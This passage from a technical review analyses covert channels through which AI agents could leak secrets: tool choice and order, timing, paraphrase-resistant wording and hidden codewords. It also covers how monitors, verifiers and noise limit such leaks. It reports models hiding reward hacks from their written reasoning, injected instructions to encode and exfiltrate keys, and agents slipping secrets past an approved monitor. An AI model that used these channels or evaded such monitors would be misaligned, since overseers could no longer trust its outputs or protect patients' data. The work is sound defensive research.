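For four diagnoses and five search tools used about equally often, 100 runs would show a leak of about 0.09 bits per call even if the choice of tool did not depend on the diagnosis. With 1,000 runs, this false leak shrinks to 0.009 bits. Applying the Miller–Madow correction to all three entropies removes most of it.

The correction fails for detailed records. Suppose each of 100 logs is unique because it contains exact times. Each log then appears with only one diagnosis, so the plug-in estimate is the full two bits even if the logs reveal nothing. The correction adds the same amount to $H(R)$ and $H(S,R)$, which cancels, so the estimate stays at about two bits. Testing a decoder on new logs avoids this error, because memorising the old ones doesn't help it. Counting is therefore suitable for a few tool names, but complete logs and routing traces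 need decoders.

Metere uses the corrected estimate to test a monitor of agents' outgoing messages. The tests hide random bits in text, images and sound using fifteen known methods, run the messages through the monitor, and compare the hidden bits with those a matching decoder recovers. If a decoder gets 55 of 100 bits right by luck, the plug-in estimate is 0.007 bits for each hidden bit, and the correction subtracts almost exactly that. But the correction removes only the average error, so a lucky score of 60 would still look like a small leak. The analyst therefore needs a significance test too. When Metere reports a remaining capacity of zero, the result covers only the fifteen methods and their decoders, so other methods might still work.

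### The steganographic gap

A decoder test requires knowing the secret, and Cachin's divergence requires a record of normal behaviour. Anwar and colleagues propose a measure that requires no such record, the steganographic gap. It measures how much more a message helps a reader who may know a hidden code (the Receiver) than it helps an equally capable reader who doesn't (the Sentinel).

The auditor chooses a task, has each reader attempt it with and without the message, and records the improvement. Let $I_{\text{rec}}$ be the Receiver's improvement and $I_{\text{sen}}$ the Sentinel's. The gap, and a version scaled to a maximum of one, are

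$$\Delta = I_{\text{rec}} - I_{\text{sen}}, \qquad \tilde\Delta = 1 - \frac{I_{\text{sen}}}{I_{\text{rec}}}.$$

Suppose the Receiver and the Sentinel each guess a patient's diagnosis correctly 25% of the time without an agent's message. With the message, the Receiver is right 95% of the time and the Sentinel 40%. Their accuracy improves by 70 and 15 percentage points respectively, so the gap is 55 points. The scaled gap is 55/70, or about 0.79, which means that roughly four fifths of the Receiver's gain from the message was unavailable to the Sentinel.

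The comparison is between two readers of the same message, so it works even if the message looks exactly like an ordinary one. It also measures how useful the hidden information is for the task, so one decisive bit produces a large gap, while a long but irrelevant hidden message produces none. This partly answers Schroeder de Witt's objection that a limit on bits does not necessarily limit harm.

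Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on cases where they knew what result to expect. In one test, they had a model write out its reasoning on maths problems and other tasks, then enciphered a varying share of the words with a simple cipher before showing the text to the Sentinel. The scaled gap rose smoothly from 0 when no words were enciphered to 1 when all of them were.

They then trained models to use private codewords while tracking a series of coin flips. The model with the largest set of codewords improved by 52 percentage points when given its own reasoning. A model trained without codewords gained little from the same text, for a gap of 0.92. One trained with half of the codewords gained 37 points, for a gap of 0.29. When the Receiver and Sentinel were identical models, the gap was about zero, as expected.

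The most realistic of these tests used GPT-4.1 trained on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of enciphered reasoning. The model had to write a program with a hidden backdoor, and the auditor had to identify the backdoor's trigger from the reasoning. The gap grew with the amount of training. It was smaller when the Sentinel was also based on GPT-4.1 than when it was based on the newer GPT-5, perhaps because similarities between related models help them decode each other's text. A strong general model is therefore not necessarily the best Sentinel.

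A message can leak information even when the gap is zero. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications in a negative tone for English applicants and a positive one for Welsh applicants. The original model could predict the loan decision from the summary as well as the trained one could, about 88% of the time, so there was no positive gap. By their definition the tone isn't steganography, because any capable reader can understand it, but it would still be a leak if a policy forbade readers to learn the decision. Similarly, if the hospital's agent consults the drug database only for pregnant patients, anyone who knows this can infer pregnancy from the log equally well, and the gap is zero. The hospital would need the decoder test to find that leak.

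The measured gap also depends on the task. In one experiment the cipher left numbers unchanged, so the Sentinel could still use the reasoning to solve problems and the gap was near zero. The same cipher produced a large gap when the task was to detect the model's remarks that it was being tested. An auditor will miss the hidden content if they choose the wrong task or end the test before the Receiver acts on that content.

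A gap can also appear without any hidden code if the Sentinel is simply less capable than the Receiver. Anwar and colleagues suggest trying several Sentinels, since a gap that persists with very capable ones is better evidence of a hidden code. More thinking time also helped Sentinels work out the codewords and reduced the gap. A Receiver could avoid detection by deliberately doing about as badly on the task as the Sentinel, but this is harder if the auditor keeps the Sentinel's identity secret.

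Anthropic has published a different test for hidden reasoning, and according to Anwar and colleagues it was the only leading lab to have done so by April 2026. The test involves training one copy of a base model on another model's reasoning and a second copy on a reworded version. If the first copy performs better, the original wording may have contained something useful that the rewording removed. But the first copy could also perform better because the rewording dropped a legitimate step, and if it doesn't perform better, the copies might have failed to learn a code that was there.

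### Looking for hidden encoding inside the model

*Mirage* looks for signs that a model is hiding information in its output by examining the residual stream, the list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and updates. Revankar and colleagues instructed eight models, with up to 14 billion parameters, to hide information in nine ways, some by scrambling letters and some by choosing particular words. They trained a simple classifier on eight of the ways and tested it on the ninth, leaving out each way in turn. For each model, the average score over the nine tests was between 0.975 and 1, where the score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random case of hiding above a random harmless case.

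They then gave Qwen-7B five tools, put passwords and keys in its instructions, and tried 126 scenarios. In 81 of these, an attack told the model to encode the secrets and send them out. One part of the monitor read the model's internal state while it wrote, and scored 0.677. It missed cases in which the model asked a tool to do the encoding, because the model then did no encoding itself. A second part read the state just before the model began its answer, and scored 0.913. Together the two parts scored 0.918 and, at fixed alarm thresholds, flagged 69 of the 81 attacks. There was no leak in 27 of the 81 attacks because the model had refused to encode anything.

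The abstract of *Mirage* contrasts the 0.918 with a score of 0.518, close to guessing, for detection from outputs alone. This comparison is unfair to output monitoring because the 0.518 comes from a different set of tests and from a single method, which measures how surprising the text is to a language model. On those tests, *Mirage* scored 0.969, but measuring the share of digits in the text scored 0.874. An analyst who had measured only how surprising the text was might have concluded that it showed no sign of encoding.

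Output monitoring was weaker against ways of hiding information that it had not been trained on. A text classifier trained on eight ways of hiding averaged 0.846 when tested on the ninth, but on the hardest one it scored 0.295, far worse than guessing. The monitor's lowest score for the same model was 0.983. Its advantage over the classifier was greatest on a kind of hiding that the defender had not anticipated.

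The false alarm rate depended heavily on the model. On 46 harmless tasks related to encoding, such as explaining how a common code works, the monitor gave false alarms on 0% of tasks with Qwen-7B, 18.8% with Mistral-7B and 100% with Phi-3.5. In Phi-3.5, the internal states for explaining an encoding and for secretly using one were too similar for the classifier to separate. The monitor gave no false alarms on 1,489 ordinary responses, which had little to do with encoding, but that result is still consistent with a true rate of up to 0.25%, or 2,500 false alarms per million responses.

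A monitor can also score low because many attempted attacks leak nothing. On the larger Qwen-14B, the monitor scored only 0.640 over 1,266 attempted attacks. Nearly all of that shortfall came from attacks in which the model produced no encoded text. The monitor perfectly separated the 35 responses that did contain encoded text from harmless ones. Reports of detection rates should therefore state how many of the cases contained a leak.

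Revankar and colleagues tried to evade their own monitor. At its normal threshold, every attempt that suppressed the signal also ruined the encoded message. They did not test a model trained to evade the monitor, which would be a harder test. The results are also weak evidence about tool choices, because the monitor detects the process of converting a secret into a code, and an agent that picks a different search tool for each diagnosis may need little conversion.

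### What happened when training penalised written reasoning

Detections can fall because a model behaves better or because its behaviour has become harder to detect. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example from a small training run that was not part of any released model. Training put pressure on the model's written reasoning, and Google looked at reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn the training reward without doing the task properly. Over the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

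An overseer who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate. This supports the view that pressure on the reasoning caused the model's silence about hacks, although the evidence comes from only two small runs.

Leaving something out of its reasoning requires no code and no receiver, so the model did not necessarily send a hidden message. The case still matters for measurement, because if the hospital trained its agent to avoid setting off a particular leak decoder, a lower score from that decoder afterwards would be weak evidence of less leakage. The hospital should test with decoders not used in training and recheck the upper limit.

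### Trained, instructed and spontaneous cases

The codewords and ciphers that Anwar and colleagues studied came from training or from the researchers themselves. In the experiments with *Mirage*, the model followed instructions to hide something. These cases are useful for testing detectors because the researchers know what is hidden, but they can't show whether models would hide information unprompted, or how often they do so in ordinary use.

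*Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that models spontaneously hide information in text. Agents were told to keep a secret confidential but earned a reward when a partner identified it. Some frontier agents conveyed the secret through messages that a monitor had approved. The reward gave them a reason to do so, which an ordinary task may not.

The studies discussed so far provide the following evidence of models deliberately conveying a secret through each signal:

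| Signal | After training | On instruction | Spontaneously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written text | Yes | Yes | Yes, in some models with a reward |
| Choice and order of tools | None | None | None |
| Timing | None | None | None |
| Expert routing | None | None | None |
| Attention pattern | None | None | None |

Related experiments come close to filling some of the empty rows. In the watermarking experiments by Huang and colleagues, tool choices carried an identifier, but software made those choices from the model's stated probabilities. One model learned in training to use information about later tokens that leaked through expert-choice routing, but only to improve its own predictions. Pruthi and colleagues used training to produce misleading attention maps, but those maps did not send anyone a message.

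Of the missing tests, direct tests of routing and attention would matter mainly where someone receives these signals without the text or can't recompute them exactly. Testing tool choices is more urgent, because an agent with several acceptable options needs no unusual ability to choose between them based on a secret. A useful first experiment would give an agent a secret and reward it for conveying the secret, limit the reader to the names and order of the agent's calls, and apply the decoder test to the resulting logs.

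## Reducing capacity by fixed rules, noise and delay

In one turn, the hospital's agent can hide up to 7.9 bits in its choice and order of tools. Fixed rules that make it always use the same search tool and make its calls in alphabetical order would remove 6.9 of those bits with almost no drawback. The last bit comes from whether the agent consults the drug database, and it is harder to remove because that choice affects the quality of the work. Noise and delay can make such a choice less informative to an outsider, but they usually leave some capacity and also interfere with honest work.

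### Fixing the choices that don't matter

Canonicalisation means rewriting equivalent choices into one standard form, so that the choice between them carries no information. Suppose a tool accepts five named settings in any order. There are 120 possible orders, so the order alone could carry 6.9 bits per call. If the hospital's software sorts the settings by name before sending the call, the order carries no information and the tool works as before. Tailor proposes a verifier that standardises field names, the precision of numbers, the order of tool calls and the format of arguments. Metere describes a monitor that makes similar changes to outgoing text, such as removing invisible characters and replacing letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones.

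This is safe only if the versions are equivalent. In one of Tailor's examples, two versions of a short message differ in field order and in one word, "report" in the first and "notify" in the second. The verifier's standard form uses "report". If both words trigger the same action, the agent loses nothing. If "notify" would have alerted a doctor and "report" only adds a line to a file, the rule has changed what the agent does.

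The five search tools need a tie-breaking rule. The simplest is to use the tool that comes first alphabetically. If the hospital wants to spread its searches across all five, it can use a public random number to pick the tool. Tailor suggests taking the number from a randomness beacon, a service that publishes new random numbers on a schedule, so that anyone can check whether the number selects the tool in the log. A private random number would be less safe, because dishonest serving software could keep drawing until it got the tool it wanted. If the rule combines the beacon's number with the conversation so far, as in Tailor's design, the number must be published after the agent has finished writing, or the agent could adjust its wording to steer the choice.

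| Choice in one turn | Bits before | Rule | Bits after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which search tool to use | 2.3 | Always the same one | 0 | None, if the tools are equivalent |
| Order of the four calls | 4.6 | Alphabetical | 0 | None, if the calls are independent |
| Whether to consult the drug database | 1 | Always consult it | 0 | Many needless calls |

The software has to apply these rules before the calls leave the hospital. If it only edited the log, replacing every search tool's name with "search" and sorting the entries, the contractor would learn nothing from the choice or order of tools, but the search company would still see which of its tools the agent had used.

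An operator can also eliminate a channel by no longer sharing the resource it uses. Gligor describes giving each level of secrecy its own part of the computer's memory, so that a program at one level can't signal to a program at another by filling the memory. This wastes memory whenever one level needs less than its share. The system can also separate levels in time by running programs side by side only if they have the same level, but if every waiting program has a different level, all processors except one stand idle. An AI service could similarly process each customer's requests in separate batches. That would stop one customer's requests from affecting another's expert routing, but smaller batches use the hardware less efficiently.

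### Why noise slows a channel without closing it

Where a choice does matter, an operator might add noise instead of a rule. Suppose an agent chooses among four tools, and the software replaces half of its choices with a random draw from the four. A quarter of these draws happen to match the agent's choice, so the agent's tool gets through with probability 5/8, and each of the others appears with probability 1/8. The capacity per choice is

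$$C = 2 - H\left(\tfrac{5}{8}, \tfrac{1}{8}, \tfrac{1}{8}, \tfrac{1}{8}\right) \approx 2 - 1.55 = 0.45 \text{ bits.}$$

The noise removes more than three quarters of the capacity, but it also sends 37.5% of the calls to a tool the agent didn't choose. That could do a lot of damage if the tools differ in quality, and if they don't, a tie-breaking rule would have cut the capacity to zero.

| Choices replaced at random | Choices that change | Capacity per choice | Choices needed for a 512-bit key |
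|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2 bits | 256 |
| 25% | 19% | 1.01 bits | about 510 |
| 50% | 37.5% | 0.45 bits | about 1,100 |
| 75% | 56% | 0.12 bits | about 4,300 |
| 90% | 67.5% | 0.02 bits | about 25,000 |
| All | 75% | 0 bits | impossible |

The capacity reaches zero only when the agent's choice no longer affects the signal at all. Until then, a patient sender can get a message through by adding enough redundancy, as Lampson noted about faint effects. The same was true of random errors in a routing trace.

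Noise protects small secrets less well than it protects keys. If each of the four tools stands for one of the four diagnoses, a contractor who sees a single noisy choice can guess the diagnosis 62.5% of the time, compared with 25% without the log. If the agent signals the same diagnosis on three visits, a contractor who goes by the most frequent tool is right about 74% of the time.

In Metere's experiments with images, one filter slightly coarsened the colours to destroy data hidden in the finest detail. When the filter treated only one of the three colour values in each pixel, chosen at random, the receiver still read 83.3% of the hidden bits correctly. If the errors are independent, each hidden bit still carries about 0.35 bits of information, so the sender could get data through by adding some redundancy. When the filter treated all three values, the receiver read 50% correctly, no better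 than guessing.

Noise works well when nobody needs the value it changes. Gligor gives the example of process identifiers, the numbers an operating system assigns to running programs. If the system counts upwards, a program that starts two others can tell from their numbers whether someone else started one in between. In most systems this channel can carry 10 to 500 bits per second. Assigning unused numbers at random makes the rate negligible and has almost no drawback, because programs work the same whichever number they get.

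Tool-call identifiers are similar. Random identifiers hide how many calls other users made, but dishonest serving software could put a message in the identifier itself. A string of 24 letters and digits can hold about 143 bits. If the software instead computed each identifier from a public random number and the call's position in the log, the identifier would still look random, but an overseer could check it.

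### Paraphrasing hidden messages away

Having another model rewrite a text should damage a message hidden in its wording. *Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography* tested this defence with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 13 prompts, which ranged from minimal edits to a complete restructuring. The error rate in the hidden bits rose from 12.8% to 48.7%, where 50% would mean the receiver was guessing.

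To convert these rates into capacity, suppose that the channel flips each bit with the same probability $e$, regardless of its value and of what happens to the other bits. This is a binary symmetric channel, and its capacity is

$$C = 1 - h(e),$$

where $h(e)$ is the same entropy as in Fano's inequality. Paraphrasing then cuts the capacity from 0.45 to about 0.0005 bits per coded bit. (Coded bits are the ones the sender actually puts into the text, including any redundancy to correct errors.) A 128-bit secret would need roughly 260,000 coded bits instead of about 290.

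The estimate is very sensitive to the error rate because the rate is so close to 50%. At 48% the secret would need about 110,000 coded bits, and at 49.5% about 1.8 million. Averaging over prompts adds to the uncertainty. If 12 of the prompts had produced an error rate of exactly 50% and one had produced 33.1%, the average would still be 48.7%. But with that one prompt, the channel would have a capacity of 0.084, and about 1,500 coded bits would be enough to send the secret. An operator should therefore measure the error rate for the prompt they will use.

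The independence assumption may also fail. If a rewrite drops a word, the receiver may lose its place and misread everything after that point, although much of the message is still there. Half of the later bits would then count as errors, and the formula would underestimate the remaining capacity.

The larger problem is that a sender who expects paraphrasing can adapt. A useful paraphrase keeps the meaning, so it also keeps any signal hidden in the meaning, such as which of two acceptable plans the agent recommends. Tailor tested paraphrasing on agents that communicated through structured messages, where much of what a sender could vary was choices of this kind. Without a defence, a decoder identified the hidden information 31.5 percentage points more often than the best blind guess. Paraphrasing reduced that advantage only to 24.1 points, and the share of tasks with exactly the right result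 fell from 62.5% to 59.7%.

Paraphrasing makes most sense for the hospital's emails and summaries, provided that somebody checks that the rewrite hasn't changed any doses or names. It doesn't remove information hidden in the choice of tools. The rewriting model also chooses words, so the hospital has to trust it not to hide information of its own.

### Random delays and fuzzy clocks

*Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* (2015) notes that random delays usually leave some capacity in a timing channel, and that the proposed methods work only for particular workloads.

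A delay slows honest use less if it affects mainly the sender. Gligor recommends placing delays where a program receives an error because a resource has run out. Such errors are rare in normal use, but a sender who signals by causing them has to wait each time. Suppose each of an agent's calls takes one second, and the agent can choose whether it succeeds or fails. The channel can then carry one bit per second. If the software holds back every failure until ten seconds after the call began, Millen's equation becomes $x^{-1} + x^{-10} = 1$, and the capacity falls to 0.26 bits per second. An honest agent whose calls fail 1% of the time would need an average of 1.09 seconds per call, so the delay would remove 74% of the capacity while slowing the honest agent by 9%.

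Fuzzy time makes the receiver's clock less precise. Hu, an engineer at Digital Equipment Corporation, developed it for a secure operating system on the company's VAX computers. Programs on these machines could signal to each other by heavily using the bus, the shared connection to memory, which slowed other programs down. This channel could carry more than 1,000 bits per second. With fuzzy time, the system holds back every event that could serve as a clock, such as notice that a disk read has finished, and delivers the held events together at random intervals averaging 20 milliseconds. The receiver gets about 50 readings per second instead of 1,000, and the sender doesn't know when they happen.

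Fuzzy time took up only 5–6% of the processor's capacity in benchmarks. Gray points out in *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* that this figure measures throughput, and that individual responses may take noticeably longer. A disk request has to wait for one tick and its reply for another. The method also needs random numbers so quickly that the designers settled for a faster, weaker generator. Anyone who could predict the generator's output would defeat much of the protection.

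Hu's team reported that the bus channel carried less than ten bits per second under fuzzy time. They measured this rate by building a sender and receiver, so, as Gray explains, it is only a lower bound on the capacity, and a better sender might achieve more. Gray tried to calculate the true capacity and found the problem intractable. Trostle (1993) used a mathematical model of a system with fuzzy time to predict a channel of roughly 50 bits per second, with the same average tick of 20 milliseconds. This may not be the bus channel, since one of the suggested remedies was to redesign the scheduler, but it shows that a successful test on one channel doesn't establish a limit for the whole system.

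Gray proposed probabilistic partitioning, an alternative that is easier to analyse. The bus switches at random between normal sharing and a secure mode in which each processor has fixed time slots. In a model with 100 switching points per second and 100 distinguishable signals, the capacity is almost proportional to the time spent in normal mode. It is just under 700 bits per second if the bus always shares normally, about half that if it does so half of the time, and zero if the slots are always fixed. The secure mode always looks the same to the receiver, who can therefore usually recognise an interruption and ignore it. In contrast, randomly replacing half of an agent's tool choices removed more than half of the capacity because the receiver couldn't tell which choices were genuine.

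### Batching and fixed schedules

The search company has its own accurate clock, which the hospital can't make fuzzy. The hospital can only control when the calls leave. Its software can batch the agent's calls, sending them together at set times. This hides the gaps between calls in a batch and suits calls that don't depend on one another. But if five calls each need the result of the one before, and batches leave every ten seconds, the sequence can take most of a minute.

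Metere compared two ways of limiting leaks through message timing. Rounding the send times left about a fifth of the timing channel open, while releasing messages at a steady rate reduced the measured leak to zero. But the sender in this test produced messages faster than the monitor released them, so there was always a message waiting. The release rule only requires a minimum gap between messages, and the test did not cover a sender that leaves longer gaps.

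The difference can be large. Suppose the hospital allows at most one call every ten seconds, and the search company can measure timing differences of 0.02 seconds.

| Release rule | Timing capacity |
|---|---|
| Calls at least ten seconds apart | 0.67 bits per second |
| Calls only at fixed ten-second marks | 0.1 bits per second |
| Calls at every mark, with dummy calls when the agent has nothing to send | 0 |

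When calls are restricted to fixed marks ten seconds apart, the agent can still send one bit per mark by making a call or leaving the mark empty. Filling the empty marks with dummy calls removes that bit if the company can't distinguish them from real ones. This would mean 8,640 searches a day even if the agent had no work, and the hospital might have to pay for them. Metere's monitor can send dummy traffic but doesn't by default.

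### Predictive mitigation

Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010), in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, developed a method that can keep leakage within any chosen limit by giving up some speed. The software predicts when messages will be ready, using only information that isn't secret, and releases them on that schedule, holding any that are ready early. If no message is ready in time, the prediction has failed and the software switches to a slower schedule. An outsider learns only from these failures, because all other timing follows the published schedule.

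A simple version shows how the limit works. Suppose the schedule starts with one call every ten seconds, and the interval doubles whenever a call isn't ready. The first failure can happen after 10 seconds, the second no sooner than 20 seconds later, the third 40 seconds after that, and so on. There is time for at most 13 failures in a day. Each one happens at one of the day's 8,640 ten-second marks, so the timing can carry at most

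$$\log_2 \sum_{k=0}^{13}\binom{8640}{k} \approx 137.5 \text{ bits per day.}$$

If the agent could leave any mark empty without a penalty, the limit would be 8,640 bits. The penalty's advantage grows over time. In ten days, at most 16 failures can occur, and the total limit rises only to about 218 bits, less than half of a 512-bit key.

The drawback is that an honest agent also causes failures when it has nothing to do. In this version, an agent idle for eleven minutes would cause six failures and could then make only one call every 640 seconds. Better predictions would help, for instance if the hospital's schedule accounted for lunch breaks and nights. But the software must not speed up again in response to anything secret, or the change of speed would become another signal.

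*Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* raises two objections to the method. The workload of a general-purpose machine is hard to predict, and the method can't distinguish timing variations that might reveal a secret from harmless ones, so it slows the system down even when most are harmless. Agents probably make the first problem worse, because how long their tasks take depends on what they read. The method seems better suited to routine jobs, such as checking a fixed list of lab results every hour.

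### Verifier-bound communication

Tailor's verifier combines several of these rules. It checks a package containing an agent's message, any tool call, the timing and the technical details. The package must follow the current policy, use the right public random number and continue the recorded conversation. The verifier also requires a cryptographic proof that the software computed the message according to the rules.

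The most restrictive rule concerns the content. The agent's contribution has to fit a short standard form, such as an action and a level of confidence, and fixed software turns that form into text. The agent therefore has no choice of words. Let $S$ be the secret, $T$ the accepted messages, $A$ the information that the agents are allowed to use and $P$ the public random numbers. Let $Z_t$ be the completed form in turn $t$, and $K_t$ everything in $A$, $P$ and the earlier messages. Tailor proves that

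$$I(S;T \mid A,P) \le \sum_t I(S;Z_t \mid K_t) + \sum_t r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is an allowance for everything the verifier doesn't fully control: timing, tools, the splitting of text into tokens, and actions in the outside world.

The limits for single turns add up, as before, and a message can't add more information than the form and the uncontrolled parts contain. But the allowances are assumptions, and if they are too low, the calculated limit will be too low even though the theorem is true. Suppose the form has eight possible values, which is at most three bits, and the hospital allows one bit per turn for everything else. The limit for 50 turns is then 200 bits. If the agent could send 6.3 bits per turn by varying its delays, as in the earlier calculation with 20-millisecond steps, the limit should have been 465 bits.

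Tailor's own tests support the idea that the number of acceptable choices matters most. In a tightly controlled synthetic test, no decoder did better than blind guessing. In tests with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the decoder's advantage was 2.4 percentage points for summaries but 34.5 points each for planning and negotiation. It was 13.1 points for tool use, where the agents got exactly the right result in only 60% of tasks.

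The proofs' contribution is hard to judge because a much simpler system that only enforced a fixed message format also reduced the average decoder advantage to zero, and it had the highest usefulness score of the six alternatives. Tailor argues that proofs are necessary against senders who adapt, and tested the protocol against a program that searched for better ways to signal. That program's decoder advantage never exceeded five points. However, the worst-case estimate of the leak was 2.585 bits, the most that a choice among six options can carry, so the low decoder score isn't strong evidence that little information got through.

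The proofs are also slow. With a proof for every turn, the median turn took 27.5 seconds, so 50 turns would take about 23 minutes. With a proof only every sixth turn, the median delay on the other turns was a third of a millisecond. The verifier still ran its other checks on those turns, but it had no proof that the software followed the rules when computing the message. An auditor can ask for that evidence later. If one turn in a hundred broke the rules and the auditor checked 100 turns at random, the chance of finding at least one violation would be 63%. That might deter someone from stealing a long key over many turns, but a diagnosis can be leaked in one.

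### Metere's egress monitor

Metere's monitor is easier to add to an existing agent because it lets the agent write freely and then filters what the agent sends. Its threat model allows an attacker to control the agent completely, but not the monitor or the computer the monitor runs on, so it doesn't cover dishonest serving software on that computer. Tailor's design requires trust only in the verifier and its policy, not in the software that produces the messages.

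Text passes through ten stages. Some make changes that a reader wouldn't notice, such as removing invisible characters, and are active from the start. Others can damage legitimate messages, for example by collapsing repeated spaces and punctuation or by replacing each word on a list of synonyms with a standard choice. By default, these stages only record what they find until the operator has seen how often they would interfere with normal messages.

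In the test with fifteen hiding methods, Metere ran 20 trials for each text method and setting. The default settings reduced the capacity of the text methods by 60.2% on average. They stopped some methods completely but had no effect on four others, including the choice of synonyms. The monitor still detected these four every time. With every stage active, the measured capacity of every text method fell to zero. Metere lists message size as another possible channel, but the published results include no measurement of it.

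The result of zero for synonyms applies only to words on the monitor's list. Metere also built a stage in which a language model rephrases the whole message. This stage might catch more, but Metere left it out of the measurements because its results vary from run to run. If the language model is unavailable, the message goes out without being rephrased, so an operator who relies on this stage should check that it is running.

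Images and sound with a valid digital signature from an approved program skip the filters. This protects genuine charts and recordings from damage, but an attacker who takes over the approved program can sign anything until someone restarts it. The zeros reported for images and sound therefore apply only to unsigned files. Metere ran all these tests on the company's own product, using hiding methods built for them.

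Fourteen of the fifteen methods ended at zero capacity. The exception was average image brightness, which a sender can vary from one image to the next. The monitor can't remove this channel without making every image equally bright, which would spoil many of them. Instead, it rounds the brightness to one of $B$ levels, which limits the channel to $\log_2 B$ bits per image. The default of eight levels allows up to three bits per image, or 30 bits across ten charts. Two levels would lower the limit for ten charts to 10 bits, but would change how the charts look more.

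## Deciding how much leakage to accept

Fixed rules can cut the information that the hospital's agent could hide in its choice and order of tools from 7.9 bits per turn to one. The agent could still send that one bit by choosing whether to consult the drug database. One bit is enough to reveal a pregnancy, yet early official limits, which were set in bits per second, would let the hospital ignore this channel. A useful limit therefore depends on how few bits of the secret would do harm, how often the agent handles the same secret, and who would receive it.

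### The limits of 1985

The US Defense Department set out its limits in *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the criteria for secure computers that it adopted in 1985. It called a rate above 100 bits per second "high" because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. A computer that could leak data as fast as a common device displayed it hardly seemed secure. The department considered less than 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, and wanted systems to be able to audit any channel that might exceed 0.1 bits per second. Gligor describes the resulting policy:

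| Highest rate of the channel | What to do |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 bits per second | Ignore it |
| 0.1 to 1 bit per second | Eliminate it if possible, otherwise audit it |
| Above 1 bit per second | Eliminate it if possible, otherwise slow it to 1 or less where possible, and audit it |

Gligor admits that no specific policy justifies the values of 0.1 and 1 bit per second, which were a compromise with performance. The figure of 100 bits per second is outdated, since home internet connections now carry millions.

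A rate per second is also a poor measure of leakage from agents. If each of the hospital agent's turns takes a minute, the original 7.9 bits per turn come to 0.13 bits per second, so the hospital should audit the channel. If each turn takes 80 seconds, the rate falls just below 0.1 and the hospital may ignore the channel, although a single turn can still reveal the diagnosis.

### Satellite images and encryption keys

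Gligor gives two examples to show that the limit should depend on the secret. In the first, a system processes up to 10,000 secret satellite images of about 2.1 million bits each, and has a covert channel of 10,000 bits per second. Leaking one image takes about three and a half minutes. In an hour, a sender could leak at most 18 images, less than 0.2% of the total, and an audit would probably notice the channel being used for that long. Gligor considers this threat negligible, even though the channel is 100 times faster than the rate the Defense Department called high.

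This reasoning treats all the images as equally valuable. A sender that could tell which image mattered most might need only those three and a half minutes, as in Schroeder de Witt's argument about agents that choose what to leak. Gligor does make an exception for information about where the images came from. That information may be more secret than the images, so separate, trusted software may have to handle it.

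In the second example, a system generates 64-bit encryption keys, each used for an eight-hour session. A channel of 0.1 bits per second, which would be of little concern under the 1985 policy, leaks a key in under 11 minutes. Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second instead, so that leaking the whole key takes longer than the session.

Even that limit is too high, because an attacker doesn't need every bit. After eight hours, 57.6 bits could have leaked. The remaining 6.4 bits leave about 84 possible keys, and an attacker who can test guesses could try them all almost immediately. Keeping the leak to at most 10 bits of each key would require a limit of about 0.00035 bits per second.

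How much leakage is acceptable also depends on who could receive it. Gligor would tolerate thousands of bits per second in a system that holds only Top Secret and Secret information, because everyone who could receive a leak has at least a Secret clearance. The hospital might similarly accept more leakage to a contractor with a duty of confidentiality than to a public website.

### What a stricter limit costs

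In *Covert Channels*, Moskowitz and Kang (1994) argue that practical secure systems can never completely eliminate covert channels. A report by Australia's DST Group, a defence research organisation, calls this view reasonable, given the operational burden of eliminating them completely.

One of their examples is a database in which an update goes through only if every user with a copy agrees. A user with access to secrets can signal to an ordinary user by refusing an update. The system can obscure the signal by making other users refuse at random, but this also blocks honest updates. With 13 other users and a 5% chance that each user refuses, the channel can carry about 0.33 bits per attempt, and an honest update takes 2.2 attempts on average. With a 20% chance, the capacity falls to 0.03 bits, but an honest update takes 28 attempts.

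Sometimes a small allowance saves a lot. Fletcher, Ren and colleagues, in *Suppressing the Oblivious RAM Timing Channel*, designed a processor that works on a customer's confidential data in someone else's data centre. The data centre's operator can see when the processor uses its memory, and this timing may depend on the data. Using the memory at one fixed rate would prevent the leak but waste time and power. Their processor can instead switch among four rates, and chooses one at most 16 times during a run. The choices can therefore leak at most

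$$16 \times \log_2 4 = 32 \text{ bits.}$$

In simulations, a processor with one fixed rate needed 34% more power to match the speed of the processor allowed to leak 32 bits. Halving that allowance to 16 bits reduced speed by only 5% and slightly improved power efficiency, so most of the benefit came from the first 16 bits. The 32-bit allowance does not cover the program's finishing time, which could reveal up to 62 more bits.

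### Why a low rate is not enough

Capacity describes what a channel can carry in the long run, which may have little to do with a short message. Moskowitz and Kang illustrate this with a noiseless channel that gets slower with every use. The first bit takes one unit of time, the second takes two, the third takes four, and so on. The average rate after $n$ bits is

$$\frac{n}{1 + 2 + \dots + 2^{n-1}} = \frac{n}{2^n - 1},$$

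which approaches zero as $n$ grows. The capacity is therefore zero, yet the channel delivers a four-bit message perfectly in 15 units of time. The schedule that doubled the agent's waiting time after every missed call behaves similarly. Its long-run rate approaches zero, but it allows up to 137.5 bits on the first day.

A single bit can also trigger an action if the sender and receiver both know what it means. For example, a second agent might wait to act until it learns whether anyone is reviewing the logs that day. A channel of one bit per day would be fast enough to send that yes-or-no answer.

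Moskowitz and Kang propose using a "small message criterion" alongside capacity, which covers the length of the message, the time it takes, and how accurately it arrives. The hospital could require, for instance, that nobody who reads a year of logs can guess a yes-or-no fact about a patient with more than 60% accuracy, if both answers are equally likely beforehand. Moskowitz and Kang don't recommend specific numbers, so the hospital would have to choose its own.

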